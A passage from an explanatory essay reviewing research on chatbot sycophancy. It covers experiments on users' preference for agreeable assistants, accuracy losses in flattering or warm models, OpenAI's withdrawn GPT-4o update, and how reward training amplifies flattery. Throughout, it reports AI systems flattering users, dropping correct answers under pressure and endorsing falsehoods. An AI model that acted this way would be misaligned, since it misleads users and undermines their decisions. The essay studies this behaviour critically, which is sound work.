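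Participants preferred chatbots that shared their opinion. The correlation between their support for the proposal and their trust in the chatbot was 0.29 when it argued for the proposal and −0.24 when it argued against it, where 0 means no link and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The correlations with satisfaction were weaker, at 0.22 and −0.14. Agreement may therefore affect whether people believe a chatbot more than whether they enjoy it, as the accuracy account would predict. Participants also considered the agreeing chatbots more persuasive, although the opposing chatbots changed their opinions more.

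The experiment also varied whether the chatbot behaved like an extrovert or an introvert. Introverts trusted the introverted chatbot less than extroverts did, though a general liking for similarity should have led them to prefer it. So the appeal of a shared opinion is probably not part of such a liking.

Eder and colleagues report their main results for all five topics together, so those results don't show whether people want agreement more on taxes than on space exploration. A comparison between topics would have revealed only large differences, because each topic had about 200 people. All five topics are public debates, so the experiment doesn't cover quarrels or household decisions.

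Conlon and Schwardmann also assigned tasks at random, ranging from moral choices to tax calculations. They found no significant difference in convergence between moral and other tasks. They report the effect of extra flattery on enjoyment and demand only for all tasks combined, so breaking that effect down by task would be a useful next step.

### Politics, personal matters and practical decisions compared

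The table compares the main results. The last column lists the most plausible motives given the evidence, but none of the studies establishes them.

| Topic and study | Flattery or agreement compared with | Measure | Size of the preference | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics: Rathje and colleagues | A challenging chatbot | Enjoyment and choice of chatbot | Preferred in all three experiments | Identity or comfort, and dislike of contradiction |
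| Public debates: Eder and colleagues | A chatbot arguing the other side | Trust and satisfaction | Correlations of 0.24 to 0.29 for trust and 0.14 to 0.22 for satisfaction | Accuracy, at least for trust |
| Personal conflicts: Cheng and colleagues | A disapproving chatbot | Likelihood of returning (1 to 7) | +0.61 points in live chats | Identity or comfort, and dislike of blame |
| Personal advice: Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral and a challenging chatbot | Choice of which one to continue with | 54.6% chose flattery (33.3% if choices were even) | Feeling understood |
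| Self-driving cars: Sun and Wang | A balanced chatbot | Authenticity (1 to 7) | +0.38 in a neutral tone, −0.48 in a complimentary one | Accuracy |
| Practical decisions: Conlon and Schwardmann | A default chatbot | Enjoyment (1 to 5) and wanting it again | −0.03 points and −1.5 percentage points | Accuracy |

Differences in what flattery was compared with, shown in the second column, may explain why people seem to want it about their quarrels and politics but not about their money. The strong preferences in politics and personal conflicts come mostly from comparisons with a chatbot that opposed the user, while the studies of practical decisions compared flattery with a default chatbot that already took the user's side. The topics look more alike when the comparison is the same, since flattery had little or no advantage over a default chatbot in either relationship problems or practical decisions.

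In a small study, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants gave an average trust rating of 5.49 to a balanced chatbot, 5.17 to one that reinforced their opinion and 4.56 to one that opposed it. These ratings look more like distrust of opposition than trust in agreement. The same study without the balanced chatbot would have suggested that people trust agreement. The gap between the balanced and reinforcing chatbots could be due to chance, however, since each probably had only about 30 users.

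Users can also lose trust in a chatbot that gives in. One participant considered the opposing chatbot unreliable because "it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once".

Comparisons with a neutral chatbot suggest that the topic itself matters. In personal matters, people preferred the flattering assistant to the neutral one. On political questions, people in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall rated neutral answers above answers slanted towards their own side. But they were judging answers to general questions, whereas the people in the personal comparison had just described their own problems. People who had spent five minutes explaining why they oppose the death penalty might also have been disappointed by a neutral answer.

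Extra flattery may have had little appeal in practical decisions for reasons other than money. Participants had formed their leaning only a minute or so earlier, on a task they had not chosen. Hart and colleagues found that people who are less committed to a position have a weaker preference for information that supports it. A woman who has spent months planning to put her savings into her own restaurant may want encouragement far more than someone splitting $1,000 in an experiment, even though she has much more to lose. She may also see the restaurant as part of who she is, so real financial decisions can involve identity too. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves caution that flattery may have stronger effects in areas closer to people's identity.

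Some of their tasks were hypothetical, such as deciding how much extra to pay each month for a hybrid car. Comparing these tasks with the paid ones would give a first idea of whether payment affects ratings. A better test would give all participants the same decision and pay only half of them according to the result.

To isolate the effect of the topic, researchers could randomly assign people to discuss a political issue, a quarrel of their own or a decision about their savings. Within each topic, they could randomly assign people to a flattering, neutral, default or challenging assistant, then ask everyone the same questions. They would also need to measure how sure people were at the start, since people may be more confident of their politics than of their investments.

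## Whether agreeable assistants are less useful

Whether users lose anything by preferring agreeable assistants depends on what they want the assistant for. An assistant can give correct answers, improve a piece of work, help users find their own errors, or help them treat other people better. It can do well at one of these and badly at another. For example, a student may hand in an excellent essay that a chatbot corrected and still not know what was wrong with her first draft.

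In experiments, flattering assistants gave fewer correct answers to users who were mistaken, and they left beginners' mistakes uncorrected. They had no detectable effect on a simple writing task. Assistants that argue have drawbacks too, and some methods that make a model resist mistaken users also make it resist users who are right.

### Correct answers

Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: their accuracy-first assistant, a default one, a mild flatterer and a strong flatterer. They first asked general-knowledge questions that gave no hint of the user's opinion. They then used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. After the model answered, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

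| Version | Correct on general-knowledge questions | Correct on TruthfulQA after repeated pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mild flatterer | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Strong flatterer | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The first column shows that the instructions to flatter did not make the model less knowledgeable, and the second shows how often it abandoned correct answers. The strong flatterer was told to back down, so its 8.7% mostly shows that the instructions worked. The 22-point gap between the default and accuracy-first assistants matters more to ordinary users, who usually get something like the default.

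The simulated user was also unusually persistent. In milder tests, where the user suggested a wrong answer once or just questioned the model's answer, the strong flatterer made a wrong change in at most 15.4% of cases and the accuracy-first assistant in at most 4.2%. A user who mentions a mistaken belief once will therefore usually still get the right answer, but one who keeps insisting may not.

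Training a chatbot to sound friendly can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content, then trained five models on the rewritten replies. They compared each model with its original version on questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

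The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) gives the example of a user asking whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model began, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together", then said that declassified documents supported the idea that he had escaped.

According to the paper's summary, the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher. But the average increase across all models and tasks was 7.4 points, so the larger figures must come from particular models and conditions. The average increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Even 7.4 points is a lot for models that started with error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task.

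The researchers also trained three of the models to sound cold, and these made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, so retraining alone did not cause the errors. The warm models had not become less capable in general. Four of the five did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on those tests would miss the problem.

The result suggests that friendliness and agreement are hard to separate in training. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher think that models may learn the link from human conversation, in which people often soften the truth to stay on good terms. The result does not show that friendliness alone causes errors, because the warm style included validating language as well as empathy and informality. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

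### Accuracy and approval

Naveed and Fain also had 200 Americans talk with one of their four assistants about three policies: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants rated the accuracy-first assistant as less respectful of their views than the others (3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the strong flatterer). They were also less satisfied with it than with any of the others, and they trusted it less than the default (3.73 compared with 4.26). The two flatterers did not score significantly higher than the default on any of these ratings.

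The assistant that best resisted pressure was therefore the least popular. However, participants did not knowingly choose inaccuracy. They discussed questions with no agreed answer, and the accuracy scores came from separate tests they never saw.

The low ratings could also be a reaction to the accuracy-first assistant's brusque tone, because its instructions affected its tone as well as how readily it disagreed. Separating the effects of tone and disagreement would require two more assistants, a warm one that disagrees and a brusque one that agrees.

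### Better work

One small study did include a chatbot that corrected people in a friendly way. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two faulty programs, using a flattering chatbot for one and a less flattering chatbot for the other. One program trained a model to predict people's incomes, the other to predict the quality of wine, and each contained four planted errors. In the income program, for instance, low earners outnumbered high earners ten to one, so the model could seem accurate while missing most of the high earners. Students had 10 to 15 minutes for each program.

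For both chatbots, a separate AI model that had access to the solutions identified what the student had misunderstood and passed this on. The flattering chatbot endorsed the misunderstanding with replies such as "Absolutely, your insight is well-founded", while the other corrected it with replies such as "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions".

Students reached 49% on average with the less flattering chatbot and 5% with the flattering one, where 0% is the performance of the faulty program and 100% that of a fully repaired one. They asked mistaken questions about equally often with both chatbots, and relied on the advice about equally often. The difference was that the flattering chatbot's advice more often failed to help. It gave one student code for an irrelevant fix, and the student spent several rounds trying to make the code run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't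 know, I just follow the chatbot."

Yet the students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 17 of the 24 did not notice the flattery. One student blamed the worse result on their own uninformed questions.

In Naveed and Fain's study, people liked the more accurate assistant less. Tone could explain why the student study's result was different, because the chatbot corrected the students politely. The students also wanted a working program rather than a discussion of their opinions. But there were only 24 students, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in ratings.

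The gap between 49% and 5% probably exaggerates how much reducing flattery would help in ordinary use, because the correcting chatbot received information from the other model about what each student had misunderstood. An ordinary assistant often does not detect that the user is wrong.

Flattery made no detectable difference to quality in an easier task. In Naveed and Fain's second study, 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote each draft alone, asked their assistant for feedback at least twice and made the changes themselves. Another AI model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 with no information about which assistant the writer had used. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on average. Users of the accuracy-first assistant added about 15 words to their drafts and users of the default added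 9, but the accuracy-first group's final emails were not measurably better.

This is weak evidence that flattery does no harm to writing. The results are compatible with the accuracy-first assistant having an advantage of up to 0.18 points over the default, which is more than half of the average improvement. All four assistants also had instructions to help people improve their drafts, for instance by identifying problems with grammar or tone, which probably made even the strong flatterer somewhat critical. Most participants described their English as advanced, so they may not have needed much help with a complaint about headphones.

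Users who say they like a weak draft they wrote may hear less about its faults than users who keep quiet. In another test, Naveed and Fain asked the default and accuracy-first assistants for feedback with and without a statement that the user really liked the piece. When the two sets of feedback differed in tone, the one given with the statement was more positive in 95% of cases for the default assistant and 65% for the accuracy-first assistant.

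A flattering assistant can still be more useful than no assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann found that a somewhat sycophantic default chatbot reduced errors on tasks with a correct answer.

### Discovering one's own errors

People in Hall and Hart's experiment felt they had learned more from a challenging chatbot, but people can feel they have learned something without correcting any mistakes. Bo and colleagues measured learning more directly by having students rate 12 statements about the program before and after each task, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). On statements students had been wrong about, their ratings moved towards the truth with the less flattering chatbot but not with the flattering one.

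Correction did not always work. One student wrongly believed that the model was not overfitting (learning quirks of the training data that do not hold elsewhere). The chatbot correctly said that it was overfitting, but the student ignored this and later rated the chatbot as unreliable. The accuracy account would predict this response from someone confident in a false belief.

A chatbot can also mislead people with only true information, as Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They gave 557 people a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and guessed the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even. A chatbot then showed them another sequence and they guessed again, for three rounds in all.

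If a participant guesses "even numbers that go up by 2", a chatbot that chooses an example to fit the guess might show her 8-10-12. This sequence obeys the true rule but also fits her wrong guess, so she seems to be right. A chatbot that chooses an example to contradict the guess might show 2-8-14, which obeys the true rule and proves her wrong.

Even someone who reasons perfectly can become much too confident in this way. Suppose all the numbers lie between 2 and 20, and the participant thinks there is a 60% chance that the rule is "even numbers that go up by 2" and a 40% chance that it is "any even numbers". Eight sequences fit the first rule and 1,000 fit the second. If the chatbot picked at random from the sequences the rule allows, 8-10-12 would come up one time in 8 under the first rule and one time in 1,000 under the second. Seeing it should therefore multiply her odds on the first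 rule by 125, which makes her more than 99% sure.

But the chatbot chose a sequence to fit her guess rather than picking one at random, and it would have done the same under either rule. The example therefore gives her no evidence about which rule is correct, and she should still be 60% sure.

Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this result. In a hypothetical group of 100 people with the same beliefs as this participant, 60 guess the first rule and 40 guess the second. Each then sees an example that fits their own guess. Afterwards, about 60 are almost certain of the wrong rule and about 40 are almost certain of the right one. On average, the group is no closer to the truth than before, although nearly everyone has become more certain.

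The experiment used GPT-5.1 with different instructions for choosing the examples. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
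| No instruction (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as users of the default chatbot. They also became far less sure of their guesses, which was reasonable because most of them were still wrong. In this group, 16% dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose examples fitted their guesses. If the people who left were the ones who struggled, the 29.5% figure is somewhat too high, but this could not explain a fivefold gap.

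Random examples also did better than examples chosen to contradict the guess. An assistant that ignores the user's opinion may therefore help more than one that opposes it. The difference between examples that contradicted the guess (14.1%) and examples that fit it (8.4%) could be due to chance.

The examples people saw seem to have mattered more than praise. A fifth chatbot had instructions to validate participants and make them feel intelligent, but none about which examples to show. The rule was found by 11.8% of its users, which is no worse than with the default chatbot. The puzzle was abstract, though, and nothing depended on the answer. Someone who suspects that a medicine is giving her headaches has more reason to look for counterexamples herself.

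### Better conduct towards others

An assistant's effect on how users treat other people is the hardest of the four to measure. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were less willing to apologise after flattery than after disapproval. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people were slightly less satisfied with their social lives after three weeks with a flattering assistant than with a neutral one. But neither group observed how people treated others, and people can be dissatisfied with their friends and still treat them well.

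A willingness to apologise is also a good sign only if the user was in the wrong. In the live chats about real quarrels, the disapproving assistant condemned users and the flattering assistant approved of them, both after hearing one side of the story. A better test would involve the other person. For example, if the host used one of the two assistants after the quarrel about her party, researchers could ask her brother a month later whether she had listened to him and whether they were getting on better.

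### The costs of challenge

In tests of accuracy under pressure, the simulated user is always wrong, so an assistant that never changed its answers would score very well, even if it would also ignore users who were right.

How much an assistant's agreeableness matters depends on who is using it. In 100 disputes where either the assistant or the user is right, novices might be right in 20. An assistant that always gives in would then end up with 20 correct answers, and one that never gives in would end up with 80. If the users are experts who are right in 80, these results are reversed. An assistant that keeps 90% of its correct answers and accepts 70% of correct objections would get 86 right with the novices (72 + 14) but only 74 with the experts (18 + 56), fewer than the 80 it would get by always agreeing with them.

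Models trained to resist sycophancy can also reject correct suggestions. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained three models to resist sycophancy and tested them on 1,000 questions that the models had first answered wrongly. The user suggested the correct answer but said they were unsure. The models accepted it in 65%, 72% and 80% of cases, so each rejected at least a fifth of the correct suggestions. Some caution was reasonable, because the user was unsure and offered no evidence.

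*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes unsupported pressure from feedback that contains real evidence. Several common methods for making models resist pressure also made them less responsive to evidence, apparently because both yielding to pressure and responding to evidence depend on overlapping parts of the network. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a claim when it comes from the user and when it comes from a source described as reliable. Models that deferred less to users also tended to learn less from the reliable source.

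An assistant told to challenge everything will find fault with good work too, so users learn as little from its criticism as from the praise of an assistant that agrees with everyone.

Being challenged can also make people less confident. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, participants became less confident of their opinion in 13.9% of conversations with the accuracy-first assistant, compared with 3.6% for the default. Whether that is a drawback depends on whether they were too confident before, which is hard to judge when the topic is a four-day week. The assistants did not differ detectably in how often people changed their opinions.

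A more forceful argument does change opinions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom chatbot platform. At the end of the study, some participants had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Others talked to a chatbot about autumn. The argument shifted support by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. But it moved supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions, so the shift does not show that people became better informed.

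People also liked the argument less. They rated it 1.28 standard deviations more biased than the chat about autumn, and their overall ratings were 0.45 standard deviations less favourable. However, the overall score includes the bias ratings, and a chat about autumn is unlikely to offend anyone.

A more accurate assistant cannot help users who stop using it. Another group in the study by Velez and colleagues spent eight weeks with a chatbot that added brief arguments against their view when a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs or money. Their support for the policy moved by only about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. Even so, they were slightly less willing than users of the unmodified chatbot to keep using the platform or recommend it (about 0.11 standard deviations on each question). There was no detectable drop in their use, but the researchers were paying them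 to have at least ten conversations a week.

Companies may also train assistants to avoid open argument. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that the chatbot had answered with a brief argument and generated new replies that argued openly. They scored both sets with a reward model, a program trained on preference data to predict which replies people will like. The openly argumentative replies scored 0.41 standard deviations lower. The entire drop came from replies that brought up basic income. Users had not mentioned the policy, so the lower scores may partly reflect the change of subject.

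## What users say they want, and how they rate chatbots in ordinary use

When people describe their ideal chatbot, they most often ask for the truth. Yet when OpenAI gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in training ChatGPT in April 2025, the new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. Surveys and records of ordinary use cover far more people than the experiments do, and include conversations that people chose to have. But nobody randomly assigned these users to a flattering or a neutral assistant, so differences in ratings may come from the users rather than the replies.

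### What people ask for

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, studied how 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries answered an open question about how an AI model should behave. Respondents wrote a few sentences each, as if they were instructing the model. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, followed by friendliness and care at 23% and politeness at 22%. In 18% of the answers, respondents said they did not want an AI to be biased or to influence their opinions.

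The researchers sorted the answers using a list of values that included self-respect and social recognition, and nobody asked for either. This seems to count against the identity motive, though few people would describe their own wishes in those terms. Some came close. One wanted the AI to "validate why I may feel certain ways", and another wrote that "a false compassion would go a long way".

People also meant different things by truth. Some wanted plain facts, some wanted claims backed by experts or reliable sources, and others wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves. A few wanted truths they thought were unpopular or censored. Two users who ask for the truth may therefore disagree about which reply is truthful. One participant asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and considered the models' factually correct replies propaganda.

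The gap between 49% and 23% doesn't show that people care twice as much about truth as about friendliness. The answers averaged only 40 words, so they show what came to mind first. Chatbots are already polite and friendly, and people may not think to ask for what they already get, but false statements by chatbots are a well-known problem.

The participants had also chatted with AI models and chosen between their replies. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of these conversations at random and found 12 replies that made factual claims, of which 9 contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the reply with the most mistakes. Two cases are far too few to show a general pattern, but they show that a person can sincerely want the truth and still choose a less accurate reply.

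Other users like the praise even though they know it is unreliable. Caddy (2026), in *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying*, quotes one who said, "I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits".

### Wanting the truth and rewarding agreement

Users can sincerely say they want the truth and still reward agreement, because they can only reward what they believe to be true. Suppose a user answers 100 questions in her head, gets 80 right, and then chooses between a true and a false reply to each. If she always picks the reply that matches her own answer, she would sincerely say that she chose the truth every time. But she chose the agreeing reply 100 times and the true reply only 80, so a model trained on her choices would learn to agree with her.

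She may also want different things at different times. The host who left her brother out may want an honest adviser in general, but still be glad on the evening of the quarrel to hear that she did nothing wrong. A thumbs-up that evening reflects what she wanted in the moment, and is weak evidence of the general preference she would report in a survey.

A user can also enjoy a reply without believing it, as Caddy's user illustrates. Fogg and Nass found that people enjoyed praise even when they knew it was empty. Separate survey questions about trust and enjoyment could capture this difference, which a single thumbs-up button cannot record.

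### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published after withdrawing the update, describes the updated model's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". Another OpenAI post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

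The longer post explains how this happened. In one stage of training, OpenAI scores the model's replies on several measures, known as reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. These signals include whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had good reason to try this, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

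The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had only their impressions to go on, because none of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the new version because of the users' positive response, and later called this "the wrong call".

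The update changed several things at once, so the test users may have liked its better memory or fresher information. OpenAI published no figures on how much they liked the update or why. Their approval therefore does not necessarily contradict Conlon and Schwardmann, who found that people did not want more flattery than a default chatbot gives.

After the launch, OpenAI monitored how people used the model and what they said about it. By Sunday 27 April it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Its reasons included safety concerns, such as risks to mental health and users becoming too emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

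User feedback thus counted in favour of the launch and was also among the signals OpenAI watched before withdrawing the update. The people who liked the update in tests may not have been the people who complained, but the same person could also have done both. A user who sees one enthusiastic reply may think she has had a good idea. After two days of the chatbot calling every idea brilliant, she knows the praise means nothing. The accuracy account predicts this change. In its first post, OpenAI similarly blamed itself for relying too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

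### What did GPT-4o's defenders miss?

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reports that the loss of the older model was the biggest complaint in a Reddit discussion with OpenAI's staff. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose author said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a "warmth and understanding that felt... human".

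Within days, Sam Altman promised to bring the model back. According to Fortune (2026), he offered it only to paying users and said that OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then, according to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates its appeal, since most people could not choose it and the rest had to select it themselves.

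Flattery could have been part of the appeal of the version these users missed. It was not the version that OpenAI had withdrawn in April for being too flattering, but it still often sided with users, as the experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed. Warmth, a familiar style and anger at losing a choice could also explain the protests.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English #keep4o posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. One user did not care whether the new model was smarter, and said that plenty of smart people are "assholes". Another had named the chatbot Rui and felt that Rui could not exist on any other model.

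*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. An AI model sorted them, and 22,879 gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to the changes. Each post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and a continuing relationship | 37% |
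| Style and quality of the replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared history | 11% |

None of these categories covers agreement with the user. A post that praised GPT-4o for being supportive would count under trust or style, whether the user meant a kind tone or constant approval. People are also unlikely to write in public that they miss being flattered. Flattery's lack of prominence in these posts is therefore weak evidence that it did not matter.

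It is easier to find users who say they want warmth. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that users called GPT-4o's successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who said the old model was "like a friend of my heart". But it also quotes an English-speaking user whose complaint was about accuracy, and who found that the new model struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself.

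Familiarity probably mattered too. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, and some users had built their working methods around how it responded. Users who missed only its agreement could have looked for another agreeable chatbot, but only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. This is weak evidence that they missed something more, because people who had happily switched had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o.

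Some users objected to the way OpenAI made the change. Lai found that users also mentioned rights or choice in 52% of posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. But only 31 posts contained the stronger words, and the two measures partly overlap because calling a change "forced" already implies a lack of choice.

The people who posted were also unusual. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, which averaged almost ten posts each, while hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT. These studies can explain why some devoted users protested, but they provide little evidence about what the rest wanted.

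A blind test could separate the explanations. Former GPT-4o users would talk to GPT-4o and to two warm versions of a newer model, only one of which agreed with everything. If they liked both newer versions as much as GPT-4o, they had missed its warmth. If they liked only the agreeable version as much, they had missed the flattery. If they still preferred GPT-4o to both, they had probably missed its style.

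### How users rated risky conversations with Claude

The largest published study of ratings in real conversations comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could leave users with false beliefs, value judgments that were not really their own, or actions that did not fit their values. For example, a user might ask whether her partner is manipulative, and Claude might confirm it after hearing only her side.

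In one study, an AI model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by their potential to distort users' beliefs or actions. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and about 1 in 6,000 had severe potential to distort the user's actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type.

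Claude most often risked distorting people's beliefs by validating what they already thought, with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "EXACTLY". Users usually invited this by asking questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely objected to the answers.

The researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true of all three types of harm, and the pattern was similar across topics.

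The ratings differed when the user seemed to have acted on the conversation. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then returned with comments such as "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me". Conversations like these received a lower share of thumbs-up than average. But users who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still rated their conversations above average.

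Anthropic describes this as a gap between how users see such conversations in the moment and how they experience them later. The evidence is indirect, because nobody asked the same users to rate the same conversation twice. The low ratings also partly result from the method. The researchers often identified harmful actions by users' expressions of regret, and people who have just said they regret following advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up.

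Users with false beliefs continue to approve of chatbots that agree with them, and their ratings look the same whatever their motive. A user convinced that her colleagues are spying on her will think a chatbot is right if it confirms this. She may give it a thumbs-up because she sincerely wants the truth, or because she wants to protect a flattering picture of herself as someone important enough to spy on.

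Users give some of these high ratings for reasons other than flattery. When Claude writes a complete message to an ex-partner, the user may be pleased because it saved her an hour of work. A thumbs-up can mean that the reply was convenient, comforting or correct, or that it took the user's side.

Differences between users could also produce this pattern, even if flattery had no effect on ratings. Suppose that generous raters give a thumbs-up 90% of the time and strict raters 60% of the time, whatever the chatbot writes. If generous raters also seek validation more often, they might account for 80% of the flattering conversations and 40% of the others. Flattering conversations would then have an 84% approval rate, compared with 72% for the others. Comparing conversations on the same topic does not remove this problem, because generous and strict raters both discuss relationships, for example.

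If users had noticed and disliked this kind of validation, they would probably have given low ratings. The study is still important evidence about incentives because, whatever the reason for the thumbs-up, a company that trained on these clicks would reward some of the conversations it most wants to prevent.

### How ratings become training

Researchers knew of this risk before the GPT-4o episode. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper cited by Naveed and Fain, found that preference data can favour replies that agree with the user even when those replies are no more truthful. Its lead author, Mrinank Sharma, also led the Claude study.

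Developers commonly use such data to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score. The standard formula assumes that the chance of people preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. If p is the share of raters who pick the flattering reply, its lead in score is

s = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If raters pick the flattering reply 55% of the time, s is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If they pick it half the time, s is zero.

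The developer then trains the chatbot to write higher-scoring replies. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so that training doesn't raise the score at the expense of everything else. In the usual mathematical treatment, full training multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by e^(s/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The table shows the effect on a model that originally flatters half the time, if the flattering and honest replies are otherwise equally good.

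| Strength of the penalty (β) | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Share of flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% |

When the penalty is weak, training turns raters' slight preference for flattery into a chatbot that flatters almost everyone. Training favours whichever reply scores higher, so it does not preserve the raters' 55–45 split.

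The 55% also doesn't show which raters want flattery or how much. All raters could share a mild preference for it, or one in ten could always choose it while the other nine choose at random (10% plus half of 90%). The reward model would give flattery the same lead of 0.2 in both cases. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object to this kind of averaging because it hides conflicts between people who want different things from an AI.

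Other reward signals can cancel out a flattering reply's lead in user ratings. Suppose the honest reply scores 0.1 higher on accuracy and the flattering one scores 0.2 higher in user ratings. If accuracy counts for 80% of the total and ratings for 20%, the honest reply wins by 0.04. If each counts for half, the flattering reply wins by 0.05. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI described this kind of shift after the April update, when a new signal from users weakened the one that had kept flattery down.

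Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's own reward models would push Claude towards replies that could disempower users. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to pick the best answers. Selecting more strictly by score barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, was therefore less likely to favour disempowering ones than the thumbs-up data would suggest, but it did not reliably reject them either. The prompts were artificial, and the AI model that judged the replies was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

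### What developers now do about it

Developers now often train models on artificial examples based on written principles as well as on people's ratings, although Sharma and colleagues note that human feedback still plays a central part.

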